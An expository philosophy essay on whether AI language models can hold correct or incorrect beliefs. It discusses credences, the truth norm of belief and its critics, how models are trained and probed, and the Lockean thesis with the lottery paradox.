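# Whether AI systems can hold beliefs that are correct or incorrect

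## Beliefs, degrees of confidence and what "correct" means

Philosophers use "belief" to mean the attitude of taking something to be true. People call a false belief incorrect or mistaken, but they don't ordinarily say the same of a false daydream. Whether an AI system can be mistaken in this sense depends partly on what beliefs are and partly on why falsehood counts against them. For example, a student might believe that the capital of Australia is Sydney, a guidebook might print it, and a chatbot might give it as an answer. The claim is false in all three cases, because the capital is Canberra, but that doesn't settle which of the three is mistaken.

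Suppose a student's answer, a book and a chatbot's reply all contain the sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia". The student is clearly mistaken, because she believes something false. The book contains an error, but a book has no beliefs. Its author may have believed the sentence, in which case the author is mistaken. Or the author may have written "Canberra" and a careless editor changed it without thinking, in which case nobody believed the falsehood. The chatbot is harder to classify because no author meant its sentence, yet something inside the system led it to produce "Sydney" rather than "Canberra". That might also lead it to plan a visitor's trip to the national parliament around a flight to Sydney. Philosophers disagree about whether this is enough for a belief.

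### Propositions, beliefs and credences

The student, the book and the chatbot have a proposition in common. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, and sentences in different languages can express the same one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of "snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss". People can take different attitudes to the same proposition. One student believes that Sydney is the capital, another doubts it, and a hotel owner in Sydney may wish it were true.

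Belief in this sense needn't involve reflection, and it doesn't imply doubt the way "I believe the shop is open" does in conversation. A person can also believe something without thinking about it at the time. The student believes that Sydney is the capital even while she is asleep, because the thought would come to her if someone woke her and asked. *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025), an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives as examples the beliefs that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey, that 2 + 2 = 4 and that God exists. According to the entry, the usual view is that such varied beliefs share a role in action: someone who believes a claim is typically disposed to act as if it were true. If the student wants to see the Australian parliament, for example, she books a flight to Sydney.

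Philosophers write a degree of confidence, or credence, as a number from 0 to 1. At 0 a person is certain that a proposition is false, at 1 she is certain that it is true, and at 0.5 she thinks the two equally likely. Betting is a common way to fix the number. Suppose someone thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed. Her credence *c* that it is open then satisfies *c* = 3(1 − *c*), so *c* = 0.75. A bet that pays $1 if the restaurant is open, and nothing otherwise, is worth 0.75 × $1 to her, so she should pay at most 75 cents for it.

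A belief may not simply be a high credence, because the two seem to work differently in reasoning. Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, quotes the philosopher Julia Staffel's point that someone who relies on an outright belief takes the proposition for granted and rules out its being false, whereas someone who reasons with a high credence leaves that possibility open. For example, a student might want to visit Australia's capital. If she outright believes that it is Sydney, she compares the prices of flights there. If she has a credence of 0.9 that it is Sydney, she allows that she could be wrong and might look it up before she pays.

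Some philosophers conclude instead that credences could do everything outright belief is supposed to do, so outright belief has no role of its own. In *Belief*, MacFarlane (2023) attributes this view to radical Bayesians, who model all rational opinion with credences. More moderate Bayesians allow that beliefs simplify decisions, and many epistemologists think that beliefs supply the premises of practical reasoning. MacFarlane himself proposes that belief serves to coordinate people with one another.

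The choice matters for correctness. If the student outright believes that Sydney is the capital, she is wrong. If she has a credence of 0.9, she is further from the truth than a classmate with a credence of 0.2, but it's less obvious that she is wrong, since she allowed that it might be another city.

### False, incorrect, unjustified, to blame

Several complaints pass under the word "mistaken", and they can come apart.

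In the mildest sense, an incorrect belief is one whose content is false. A belief is true if and only if the world is the way the believer takes it to be. *Propositional Attitudes*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares beliefs to declarative sentences in this respect. So the guidebook's sentence and the student's belief are false in the same way. If someone daydreams about living in Sydney and imagines that it is the capital of Australia, the content of the daydream is false too, but nobody would think of correcting the dreamer.

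When we call a belief incorrect, we find fault with the attitude as well as its content. *The Aim of Belief*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who imagines that snow is black. Her imagining is not defective, but if she believed the same proposition, something would be wrong with her belief.

A belief is unjustified when the believer's evidence doesn't support it well. Suppose a student knows only that Australia's capital is either Canberra or Melbourne, tosses a coin, and believes it's Canberra because of the toss. Her belief is correct but unjustified. Suppose a classmate believes it's Sydney after reading so in an atlas that has always been reliable, and has no reason to suspect a misprint. That belief is justified but incorrect.

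Blame applies to the person who holds a belief, and it doesn't depend only on how well the person's evidence supports that belief. A child whose parents taught him to trust horoscopes may have badly supported beliefs about the coming week, but few people would blame him for them. A pharmacist who doesn't open recall notices may have only favourable evidence about a drug, but if it turns out to be dangerous, her customers will blame her for not looking.

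Philosophers disagree about how far a good excuse differs from a justification. Timothy Williamson describes a visitor to a zoo, John, who sees a zebra and believes that it is one. John is unaware that the zoo has replaced most of its other animals with cleverly disguised farm animals. His belief is true and reasonable, yet Williamson thinks that John doesn't know the animal is a zebra and needs an excuse for believing it. The excuse is that he couldn't tell his situation apart from one in which he knew. Critics reply that this belief needs no excuse, and that if anything about John needs correcting, it is his false background belief that all the animals in that area are zebras. The two sides agree on the facts about the zoo and on the truth of John's belief, but disagree about whether he has fallen short of any standard.

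### The usual principle

Most discussions of correct belief start from the principle that a belief is correct if and only if the proposition believed is true. In *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, Ross and Schroeder (2011) use a closely related principle, which they call Correctness, to test theories of what belief is. Under this principle, someone who believes *p* is right about whether *p* if *p* is true, and wrong if *p* is false. Ross and Schroeder regard this as close to undeniable.

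The principle classifies beliefs as correct or incorrect, but it doesn't explain why the distinction should matter. One could also classify beliefs by whether they are about Australia, but that wouldn't make any belief better or worse than another. Four accounts try to explain why correctness matters.

According to the truth norm, someone with a false belief has violated a standard that has real authority over believers. Normativists add that being subject to such a norm is part of what makes a state a belief, which other philosophers deny. The knowledge norm is stricter, since it permits believing something only if one knows it. The Lockean thesis is that to believe something is to have a credence in it above some threshold, and a companion version relates rational belief to rational credence in the same way. Ross and Schroeder defend the reasoning disposition account, on which believing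 something involves an automatic tendency to treat it as true in reasoning, which the believer can override when an error would have serious consequences.

Not all of these accounts compete. The truth norm and the knowledge norm are about the standard a belief has to meet, while the Lockean thesis (in its simple form) and the reasoning disposition account are about what a belief is. Someone could therefore accept the truth norm together with either account of what belief is. The two norms differ, though, in the case of the student who picked Canberra by tossing a coin. She satisfies the truth norm but violates the knowledge norm, because a lucky toss doesn't give her knowledge.

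### How a language model is made and read

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a kind of artificial neural network. The network consists of layers of simple units with connections between them, and each connection has a numerical weight. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain how developers set those weights. The model handles text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each point in a text it computes how probable every possible next token is, given the ones so far:

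P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

For instance, the model might give "be" the highest probability after "To be or not to". To produce text, the system picks a likely token, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text.

In pre-training, developers run the model over text from websites, books and articles, often trillions of words. An algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Nobody at this stage checks whether the text is true. If enough people write that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the model will do better at its task by giving "Sydney" some probability as the next word after "The capital of Australia is". Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but doesn't reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

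Fine-tuning is further training. Developers first train the model on examples of good replies to prompts. They then have people rank replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and adjust the weights to favour the kind that rank highly. A rater who knows that Canberra is Australia's capital will rank that answer above "Sydney", but one who doesn't may prefer whichever reply sounds more confident. It is disputed whether any of this training makes truth the standard for the model's internal states. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring, from the fact that developers trained a model to predict tokens, that predicting tokens is all it does. This inference leaves out fine-tuning, and it confuses the task that shaped a system with a full description of what the system can do.

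While the model processes a text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change with every input, so they are the natural place to look for what the model encodes about a particular sentence. Researchers often do this with a probe, a small classifier that they train on the activations.

Millière and Buckner illustrate the method with grammar. Researchers run sentences with known singular or plural subjects through the model and record the activations at one layer. They train the probe to tell from those activations alone whether the subject is singular or plural, and then test it on new sentences. If it does well, the activations carry information about grammatical number, but the model may not use that information. To test whether it does, researchers remove the information from the activations, leaving the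 rest intact, and check whether the model starts writing verbs that don't agree with their subjects. Researchers can train a probe for truth in the same way, using true and false statements.

Another possible measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to each possible next token. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) proposes an account of credence on which a model's strength of belief depends on these probabilities alone. But a probability of 0.9 for "Canberra" is, on its face, the probability that a certain token comes next, whereas a credence is confidence that a proposition is true. A model might divide its probability among "Canberra", "the city of Canberra" and "not Sydney, as many people think, but Canberra", although all three would give the same answer. Millière and Buckner report that the philosophers Geoff Keeling and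 Winnie Street consider the problem of deriving credences from token probabilities intractable.

### Three questions about a mistaken chatbot

To ask whether the chatbot is mistaken about Australia is to ask at least three things at once.

Whether an AI system counts as having beliefs at all depends heavily on which account of belief one accepts. Representationalists hold that a believer has an internal representation with the right content, available for use in inference and planning. On that view, the evidence has to come largely from inside the model. Dispositionalists look instead to patterns of actual and potential behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is an alien called Rudolfo, who settles into American life as a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, even if nobody knows what goes on in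 his head. A chatbot that converses fluently can look like a partial case of the same kind.

Millière and Buckner survey a range of positions on whether models have beliefs. At one end is the view that talk of a model's beliefs is a category error. At the other, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that if people are right to say that a model answers questions, they are also right to credit it with the beliefs that answering presupposes. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein are more cautious. They think there is good evidence that models represent things, but doubt that a model has anything as stable as a belief, because its answers can shift with the wording of a prompt. The answer may also differ between models.

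A state can carry information without being subject to a standard of truth. Tree rings vary with rainfall, but a tree with misleading rings hasn't made an error. A guess is right if true and wrong if false, yet it isn't a belief, so a chatbot's answers might be correct or incorrect even if the chatbot believes nothing. Being subject to a standard also differs from meeting it. A false belief is still a belief, just as an illegal chess move is still subject to the rules of chess.

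Someone can check whether the student's state meets the standard by looking at a map. With a chatbot, they first have to establish which proposition the state has as its content, and the chatbot's words may be a poor guide to that. A chatbot asked to play a confused tourist may well say that the capital of Australia is Sydney. That sentence is false, but if the model has a belief about the capital, the belief could still be correct.

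## Believing and imagining the same falsehood: is truth a norm of belief?

Suppose Leo washes dishes in a restaurant and imagines that he is its head chef. What he imagines is false, but he isn't making a mistake. He would be making one if he believed it. Hofweber and colleagues, whose example this is adapted from, add that such a belief might have benefits, like more confidence in the kitchen, but would still be defective simply because it is false.

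Leo imagines the same thing he would believe, so the difference must come from the attitudes. Believing something means believing that it is true, but imagining something also means imagining that it is true, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so this feature of belief doesn't explain the difference. It was one of the features Bernard Williams had in mind when, in 1973, he introduced the slogan that belief aims at truth.

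Many philosophers answer that a norm of truth applies to belief but not to imagination. On this view, Leo breaks a rule if he believes that he is the head chef, but he broke no such rule when he imagined it on the bus. The rule is surprisingly hard to state, though.

### Writing the rule down

Here are four candidates, where *p* is any proposition:

- Narrow "ought": you ought to (believe *p*) if and only if *p* is true.
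- Wide "ought": you ought to (believe *p* if and only if *p* is true).
- "May": you may believe *p* if and only if *p* is true.
- "Good": it is good to believe only what is true.

The brackets show that in the narrow version the "ought" covers only the believing, while in the wide version it covers the match between belief and truth.

The best-known objections to the "ought" versions come from Bykvist and Hattiangadi (2007), in *Does thought imply ought?* One of the narrow version's two claims is that if *p* is true, you ought to believe it. But there are infinitely many truths, and some are too complicated for anyone to grasp. If people can only be obliged to do what they can do, nobody is obliged to believe them all. Many others are too trivial to bother with, such as the exact number of lentils in the restaurant's storeroom.

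The other claim is that if you ought to believe *p*, then *p* is true. Since Leo isn't the head chef, this implies only that he has no obligation to believe he is, which is much weaker than saying he ought not to believe it. He also has no obligation to wear a red scarf to work, but he may wear one. So Leo's false belief doesn't violate the narrow version, even though the norm was meant to count such beliefs as wrong.

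The wide version doesn't do this either. It requires Leo's belief to match the facts, and he could achieve that by giving up the belief or by getting himself promoted. So the fact that he isn't the head chef doesn't imply that he ought to stop believing he is.

Bykvist and Hattiangadi's most ingenious objection uses a proposition that becomes false once someone believes it:

It is raining and nobody believes that it is raining.

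Suppose rain begins in a village at four in the morning, while everyone is asleep after going to bed expecting a dry night. The proposition that it is raining and nobody in the village believes that it is raining is then true, so according to the narrow version a villager, Ana, ought to believe it. If she wakes up and does, she believes both parts, including that it is raining. But then somebody believes that it is raining, so the second part is false, and so is the whole proposition. Ana is no longer obliged to believe it. If she stops believing that it is raining, the proposition becomes true again and her obligation returns.

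Philosophers call a proposition like this a blindspot. The difficulty differs from the one about complicated truths, because Ana may well be able to form the belief, but not while it is still something she ought to believe. Bykvist and Hattiangadi hold that nobody can have an obligation that is impossible to satisfy in this way, so they reject the norm.

### Permission instead of obligation

In *Should I Believe the Truth?*, Whiting accepts these objections for the sake of argument, but thinks they show only that "ought" is the wrong word. In chess it is correct to move a rook horizontally, but that doesn't mean a player ought to, since she may have a better move. There are many ways to play the Moonlight Sonata correctly, and a pianist isn't obliged to choose any particular one. Whiting concludes that you may do something if it is correct and ought not to if it is incorrect. He therefore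 prefers the "may" version.

Under this version, Leo does violate the norm. He isn't the head chef, so he isn't permitted to believe that he is, which means he ought not to believe it. The version also works for truths that are too complicated to believe. Being permitted to believe them only means that you aren't obliged to avoid believing them, which is no problem even if you can't believe them.

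The "may" version also makes Ana's problem easier, because she can comply by not believing the proposition about the rain. It only requires her to avoid false beliefs, so it can't require her both to believe the proposition and to stop believing it.

Whiting admits that a permission Ana loses as soon as she uses it is still odd. He suggests that the norm could cover only propositions that someone can believe truly. Bykvist and Hattiangadi object to such restrictions because the norm would then not apply to blindspots, although Ana clearly ought not to believe one. Whiting replies that other norms can rule out such beliefs. If Ana believed that it was raining and that nobody, herself included, believed so, she would be incoherent as well as wrong, and a norm of truth needn't explain everything that is wrong with a belief.

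Another version of the objection is that Ana may believe the whole blindspot because she may believe each part. Each part is something she could believe truly on its own, so before she wakes, she may believe that it is raining, and she may believe that nobody thinks so. Whiting replies that being permitted to believe each doesn't imply being permitted to believe both. If Isabel may marry Caspar and may marry Gilbert, it doesn't follow that she may marry both.

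A more serious problem is that someone who believed nothing at all would comply with the "may" version perfectly. Whiting accepts that belief aims at avoiding falsehood, and he hopes to derive rules about evidence from this aim, such as that you may believe what you have sufficient evidence for. But good evidence is sometimes misleading, so suspending judgement is a surer way to avoid false beliefs than following the evidence. Suppose the owner really does promote Leo, hands him a signed contract and introduces him to the staff as head chef. If Leo still refuses to form an opinion about whether he is the head chef, he seems unreasonable, but he hasn't broken this rule. The permission explains what is wrong with his earlier false belief, but it doesn't explain why he should now believe the truth.

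Other philosophers word the norm differently. Raleigh, in *Belief norms and blindspots*, defends a norm that only forbids believing falsehoods and argues that blindspots don't undermine it. Wedgwood, in *The Right Thing to Believe* (2013), answers Bykvist and Hattiangadi with a norm that also covers credences.

The "good" version avoids the problem of impossible obligations, because something can be good even if nobody can achieve it. But true beliefs don't always seem good, or false ones bad. Wei (2022), in *A Practice-based Account of The Truth Norm of Belief*, points out that many true beliefs wouldn't help anyone get what they want. Others may do harm, for instance by damaging a friendship or lowering a patient's chances of surviving a disease. A defender could reply that a true belief is always good in one respect, even if it is bad overall. However, people show little sign of valuing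 trivial truths even in one respect.

### Whether anyone can follow the rule

Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss argue that nobody can follow any norm of this kind. An investor can follow the rule "buy low and sell high" by finding out whether the price is low and then deciding whether to buy. But suppose Leo tries to follow the rule "believe that you are the head chef if you are". He first has to find out whether he is the head chef. Once he has done that, he already has a belief about it, so the rule can't guide him in forming one. If a norm has to be able to guide people, truth isn't a norm of belief.

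The usual reply is that the norm guides people indirectly. Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, offers this reply even though he rejects the norm for other reasons. Someone who wants to avoid false beliefs has reason to adopt more specific rules, such as believing something only after considering the alternatives, or only if her informants are experts. Leo, for example, can check who wrote the staff list before he makes up his mind whether he is the head chef.

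Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen argues that even the original rule makes a difference. He compares it with a rule to believe whatever is pleasant to believe. Under the pleasure rule, Leo would ask how it would feel to believe that he was the head chef, while under the truth rule he asks whether he is the head chef. He looks into different things in the two cases and may well end up with different beliefs.

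*Believing for truth and the model of epistemic guidance* (2022) questions whether people form beliefs by following rules. It cites six experiments by Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), who gave some participants an extra mental task while they took in information. These participants were much worse than the others at rejecting falsehoods, but almost as good at arriving at true beliefs. If people considered a claim neutrally before accepting or rejecting it, the extra task should have interfered with both. The results better fit the view that people accept information automatically and only sometimes go back to evaluate it.

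That would be awkward for anyone who thinks that people infer their beliefs from a norm. It is less awkward for indirect guidance, since a rule like "check with an expert" can help someone re-examine a belief she already has. The paper proposes that being guided by a norm means responding to the relevant reasons, which doesn't require inferring anything from the norm. In *Recent Work on the Normativity of Belief*, McHugh and Whiting describe a similar option, in which a norm might guide people because they have absorbed it and this causes them to form beliefs that fit it, even if it never enters their reasoning. Either proposal would answer the objection. The "good" version may not need an answer, because a claim about which beliefs are valuable doesn't have to be an instruction.

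### Correct as a belief, or correct for this person to believe

Even if the rule is clear and people can follow it, they might ask why they should. Judith Thomson warned philosophers not to assume that there is a norm with real authority wherever people use the word "correct". Wei, who quotes her, gives the example of a patriarchal society with a standard for how women should speak. A woman who speaks incorrectly by that standard isn't doing anything she ought not to do.

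When people call a belief "correct", they might simply mean that it is true. Shackel (2014) notes in *The Nought Belief Paradox* that the norm would then be trivial, since it would amount to saying that a belief is true if and only if it is true.

*The Normativity of Doxastic Correctness* distinguishes two claims that are easy to confuse:

- Leo's belief is correct as a belief if and only if it is true.
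- It is correct for Leo to have the belief if and only if it is true.

The claim about what is correct as a belief is close to a truism, but it only evaluates Leo's belief as an example of its kind. The claim about what is correct for Leo to believe has consequences for what he may do and is much more controversial. The paper argues that philosophers often defend the first claim and then assume the second without argument.

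An answer to a question can also be incorrect without being wrong to give. If a stranger asks how much money you have in your wallet and you say "None!" although you have plenty, what you say is incorrect as an answer, but it may be all right for you to say it. The paper's other example is contempt. If despising someone is correct when the person is despicable, then it is correct, as an instance of despising, to despise Adolf Eichmann. Someone whose religion forbids her to despise anyone could agree and still think it would be wrong for her to despise him.

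Defenders of the truth norm often compare belief to chess, whose rules determine what a player may do. The paper replies that a bishop moved horizontally hasn't made a chess move, whereas a false belief is still a belief. This reply depends on the choice of game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* mentions ice hockey players who deliberately spear opponents with their sticks. They are still playing hockey, and the referee penalises them because the rule applies to them. So an act can belong to a practice and also break its rules. But hockey players are bound by the rules because they have agreed to play, and nobody agrees to become a believer.

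### Part of what belief is

The most popular answer, normativism, is that the norm is part of what belief is, so nobody has to agree to it. Some normativists argue for this by asking what else could distinguish belief from imagination. But truth is also the standard for guesses, as David Owens points out, so the norm isn't enough to pick out belief. It may not be necessary either. Wei notes that philosophers usually distinguish belief by its causes and effects. Perception and inference tend to produce it, and together with desires it produces action. If Leo believes he is the head chef, he'll give orders to the cooks, but he won't if he merely imagines it. Critics reply that pretence can produce the same behaviour. An actor playing a chef gives orders too. But the actor stops when the scene ends and won't turn up at the restaurant the next day to plan the menu, so a fuller list of causes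 and effects might still be enough to distinguish belief.

Nishi Shah has a different argument, based on how people deliberate about what to believe. Suppose someone offers Leo a thousand euros to believe that he is the head chef. The offer gives him a reason to try to acquire the belief, perhaps with the help of a hypnotist. But when he asks himself whether to believe it, that question immediately becomes whether he is the head chef, and the money has no bearing on that. In contrast, a quiz show contestant can consider the size of the prize when deciding whether to guess and what to guess.

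David Velleman had explained belief's connection with truth by saying that people, or the systems in their heads that regulate belief, have truth as their goal. Shah replies that this can't explain why deliberation about what to believe is so strict about truth, when wishful thinking can affect people's beliefs as long as they don't notice it. A goal weak enough to allow wishful thinking is too weak to explain why Leo can't count the money as a reason, and a goal strong enough to exclude the money should rule out wishful thinking too. Shah's own explanation is that when Leo asks himself what to believe, he uses the concept of belief, which includes the norm of truth. Wishful thinking is still possible because it doesn't involve asking that question. Shah and Velleman later combined the two ideas, proposing that a mechanism regulates belief loosely outside deliberation and a norm governs deliberation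 itself.

People knowingly break norms they accept, which is a problem for Shah's explanation. Someone can accept that she ought to say only what is true and still tell a friend that his terrible soup is delicious. If the truth norm for belief worked the same way, Leo should be able to accept it and take the money anyway. It seems he can't, so accepting a norm doesn't explain why. Perhaps belief is not the kind of state people can produce for a reward.

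True beliefs are necessarily correct and false ones necessarily incorrect, and Ralph Wedgwood infers that this link between truth and correctness is part of the nature of belief. But not every necessary fact about a thing is part of its nature. McHugh and Whiting give the example of pleasure. Even if it is necessarily true that people ought to promote pleasure, it wouldn't follow that this "ought" is part of what pleasure is. Pleasure could be a feeling, and the moral principle a separate fact about it. Likewise, belief could be a state with certain causes and effects, and the truth norm a separate principle that applies to it.

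### Biological function and Papineau's denial

Papineau thinks there is no such principle. He agrees that people often ought to have true beliefs, but only for the kinds of reasons that apply to other activities too. Doctors have a moral duty to find out how to cure diseases, just as drivers have a moral duty to drive carefully, and nobody thinks driving has its own special kind of norm. Papineau also wants to be right about when Tottenham Hotspur are playing, because he cares about it. He thinks there is nothing wrong with having a false belief if there is no moral, personal or aesthetic reason to avoid it.

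For example, someone might be mistaken about the number of blades of grass on Papineau's lawn. If he'll never act on this belief or tell anyone about it, Papineau says, he hasn't done anything wrong. Papineau's other example is a man who has an untreatable cancer but feels well. He is confident that he is healthy, so he doesn't take the test for it. The truth would only distress him, and his ignorance makes no practical difference to anyone. Papineau thinks it would be odd to weigh the violation of a special norm against the distress the man avoids, and that if we can't, the supposed norm doesn't seem relevant to what the man ought to do.

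The cancer example is less decisive than it looks. Whether to take a test is a question about what to do, and a defender of the truth norm can agree that the man had no reason to take it. She can still say that his belief is incorrect and that he would have to give it up if he saw the results. Papineau notes that all his examples concern which evidence people collect, and that none involves ignoring evidence they already have. The blades of grass example is a better test of the norm, because it's hard to find anything that anyone in it ought to have done differently.

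Papineau accepts that false beliefs are incorrect, but he treats "incorrect" here as a variant of "false". He compares calling a belief incorrect to calling a chess move the best one. Moving your queen may be your best move, but it doesn't follow that you ought to make it if you don't care about winning and victory would badly upset your opponent.

He also explains why belief is connected with truth and imagination isn't. The function of desires is to produce particular results, such as getting food. The function of beliefs is to help people choose actions that will satisfy their desires, so beliefs have to carry accurate information about the world. If Leo wants a better menu and believes that he is the head chef, he'll order the cooks to change it, and they'll ignore him. His belief has failed to perform its function, but his daydream on the bus never had that function, so its falsehood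 isn't a failure.

This seems to explain the difference between the two attitudes without a norm. Papineau argues that the function couldn't justify a norm either. He understands a biological function as an effect for which natural selection or some similar process favoured a trait in the past. Some human hormones evolved to make people aggressive towards competitors, but that doesn't mean people ought to be aggressive. Similarly, people can't help blinking when something flies towards their eyes. If you could safely win a bet by not blinking, it would be absurd to say you ought to blink because you evolved to.

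Some philosophers call biological functions normative, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. In that sense, a heart that doesn't pump blood fails to do what it is supposed to. But nobody thinks the heart has broken a rule it ought to have obeyed. So a function can make Leo's belief incorrect as a belief, but it doesn't follow that Leo is incorrect to have it.

Papineau also imagines a community of "schmelievers". They have states that come from perception, guide their actions and have the function of tracking the truth, but they have no general rule that these states should be true. If a schmeliever is mistaken about the grass, Papineau can't see what the schmeliever has done wrong. A defender of the truth norm could reply that schmelievers do have beliefs, and that the norm applies to them whether or not they recognise it. But she would then have to explain where the norm gets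 its authority, if not from anything they accept or value.

### A practice that people share

Wei argues that the truth norm's authority comes from a social practice. In her view, a norm has authority only if there are reasons to comply with it, and a justified practice can provide those reasons. For instance, if someone commits a crime, the practice of punishment gives a court a reason to sentence him according to the law.

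A social practice has rules that people mutually recognise, even if nobody has written them down. Participants criticise each other for breaking the rules and ask for reasons, and the practice has some function in their common life. Drinking coffee after meals is only a habit, because there is no rule about it and nobody holds anyone else responsible for skipping it. Wei thinks that managing our beliefs by the truth can be a social practice. If Leo told the other staff that he was the head chef, they would ask why he thought so and expect him to change his mind. The waiters also rely on one another to find out which dishes have run out. The practice serves to produce and maintain knowledge and to help people cooperate.

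Wei adds that a practice has to be justified, since slavery was also a social practice. Her working test is whether the practice benefits its participants overall without seriously harming some of them. This answers Thomson's warning, because the patriarchal standard for women's speech would fail the test. Requiring justification also answers part of Papineau's case, because Wei agrees with him that the existence of a practice can't show that anyone ought to follow it.

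Papineau and Wei differ over whether the benefits of a practice give people a reason to follow it every time. Papineau considers a similar argument, that because people pass their beliefs on and it's hard to know which ones will matter to others, perhaps everyone should always avoid false ones. He replies that this fails if you know a fact will never matter, or if you are stranded on a desert island with nobody to tell. Wei's argument requires a reason even in those cases. This is plausible for punishment, since a judge who ignored the law whenever a sentence seemed pointless would undermine the practice. But a castaway who miscounts the palm trees doesn't seem to undermine anything. So the practice gives Leo a good reason to avoid believing falsely that he is the head chef, but it's doubtful that it gives everyone a reason to avoid every false belief.

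### Believers who aren't human

If the truth norm is part of what belief is, it applies to anything that has beliefs, including aliens and machines, and doesn't depend on human biology or society. But that makes it harder to show that a machine has beliefs, because a state could represent the world and guide action without being subject to the norm. Hofweber and colleagues use this point to argue that a language model trained only to predict text may have no beliefs.

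A justification from biological function depends on a history of selection, but that history need not be human or even genetic. Papineau allows for selection among traits that people pass on non-genetically, and for selection within a single lifetime. Velleman says that the systems that regulate belief may get their function from natural selection, from education and training, or from both. On these accounts, a state's function depends on how the state came to have its role. An exact copy of Leo that came into existence by chance would give the same orders to the cooks, but at first its states would have no function, so they could not fail to perform one.

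Wei's justification depends on society, and it applies most easily to those who can take part in the practice by giving reasons and responding to criticism. She says her argument requires only that managing beliefs by the truth could reasonably count as a social practice, whether or not most communities engage in it. This leaves unclear whether someone who has never belonged to such a community is bound by its rules.

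The moral and personal reasons that Papineau accepts depend on what people need and care about, not on whether the source of an error is a believer. A hospital has the same reason to want an accurate diagnosis from a textbook, which doesn't believe anything, as from a doctor, because a wrong diagnosis from either could harm a patient.

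## A lottery ticket that wins against the odds: the Lockean thesis

Nadia buys one ticket in a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, exactly one of which will win. She knows the odds, so her credence that her ticket will lose is 0.999. Then it wins. If she believed that it would lose, her belief was false. But she might say that she only thought losing was very likely, which it was. If so, she wasn't wrong about anything.

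The truth norm doesn't settle this, because it applies only to what Nadia believes. The Lockean thesis, unlike the truth norm, specifies how confident she has to be to count as believing something.

### How much confidence makes a belief

Richard Foley named the thesis after John Locke, who made some suggestive remarks about degrees of assent in the seventeenth century. It has two forms:

- Descriptive: to believe *p* is to have a credence in *p* above some threshold.
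- Normative: it is rational to believe *p* if and only if it is rational to have a credence in *p* above some threshold.

Foley pointed out that the descriptive form implies the normative one. If believing that the ticket will lose is just being confident enough that it will, then the belief is rational exactly when that much confidence is. The reverse inference is harder, since belief and confidence could be separate states that ought to match.

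One attraction of the descriptive form is its simplicity. Littlejohn notes in *Are there counterexamples to the consistency principle?* that it allows people to have both beliefs and credences without two systems in their heads competing to control what they do.

The lottery is a problem for both forms. Suppose the threshold is 0.98. For each of the 1,000 tickets, Nadia's credence that it will lose is 0.999, so she believes that it will lose. She is also certain that one of the tickets will win. Nadia can see that these 1,001 beliefs can't all be true, yet on the normative form she is rational to hold every one of them.

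She also can't safely combine her beliefs. She believes that the first 19 tickets will all lose, because her credence in that is 0.981, and she believes that ticket 20 will lose. But her credence that the first 20 will all lose is exactly 0.98, which isn't above the threshold, so she doesn't believe it.

If the threshold is higher, a bigger lottery produces the same result. A million tickets are enough for a threshold of 0.9999. Requiring a credence of 1 would avoid the problem, but then people would believe very little. Nadia believes that her sister lives in Leeds, but she wouldn't bet her house on it to win a penny, which suggests that her credence is below 1.

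Some philosophers think the inconsistency is harmless. Littlejohn imagines a visitors' book in which your friends each write an interesting fact, except the last, who writes that one of the earlier entries is mistaken. It might be rational to believe every entry, including the last, although they can't all be true. Refusing to believe the last friend would be dogmatic, picking a few entries to doubt would be arbitrary, and believing nothing in the book would be far too sceptical.

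It is harder to accept that someone could rationally believe three or four things that obviously conflict. Ross and Schroeder hold that it is irrational to believe every member of a small set of related propositions that can't all be true. A Lockean can agree if the threshold is high enough. When propositions can't all be true, their chances of being false must add up to at least 1. With a threshold of 0.98, each belief has less than a 0.02 chance of being false, so it takes more than 50 of them to produce a contradiction. With a threshold of 0.6, three are enough. In a race between three equally matched horses, Nadia would believe of each horse that it will lose.

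### "I took no stand"

Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath have an objection that doesn't depend on inconsistency. Suppose the threshold is 0.98, your credence in *p* is 0.99, and *p* turns out to be false. According to the Lockean thesis you believed *p*, so someone might say "Ha, so you were wrong". Fantl and McGrath think you could reasonably answer that you took no stand on whether *p* was true. You gave *p* a high probability, but you also gave its negation some. Nadia, with her credence of 0.999, could say the same about her ticket.

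Fantl and McGrath directed this objection at a fixed threshold. They preferred one that depends on the believer's practical situation, so that she counts as believing *p* if she is confident enough to act as if *p* were true. Ross and Schroeder quote the objection with approval but reply that it works equally well against this alternative. However the threshold is set, someone whose credence is just above it can still say that she allowed for the other possibility.

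They then generalise the argument:

1. If *p* is false, an attitude that commits you to acknowledging that *p* might be false can't be what makes you wrong about *p*.
2. A credence below 1 commits you to acknowledging this.
3. So a credence below 1 in a false proposition can't be what makes you wrong about it.
4. But a false belief always makes you wrong.
5. So a credence below 1 can't be a belief.

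Step 1 is the weak point. Suppose a student says, "I think the capital of Australia is Sydney, but I could be mistaken." She has acknowledged that she might be wrong, but when she looks at a map she'll find that she was. Ross and Schroeder could answer that she has both a belief, by which she takes it for granted that the capital is Sydney, and a credence, which leaves room for error. This fits their view that belief is a disposition to treat something as true in reasoning. But Lockeans deny that she has two attitudes, so they have no reason to accept step 1.

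Suppose one ticket holder has a credence of 0.979 in losing, another has 0.981, and both their tickets win. If the threshold for belief lies between those credences, the Lockean still has to explain why only the second holder was wrong, which seems strange.

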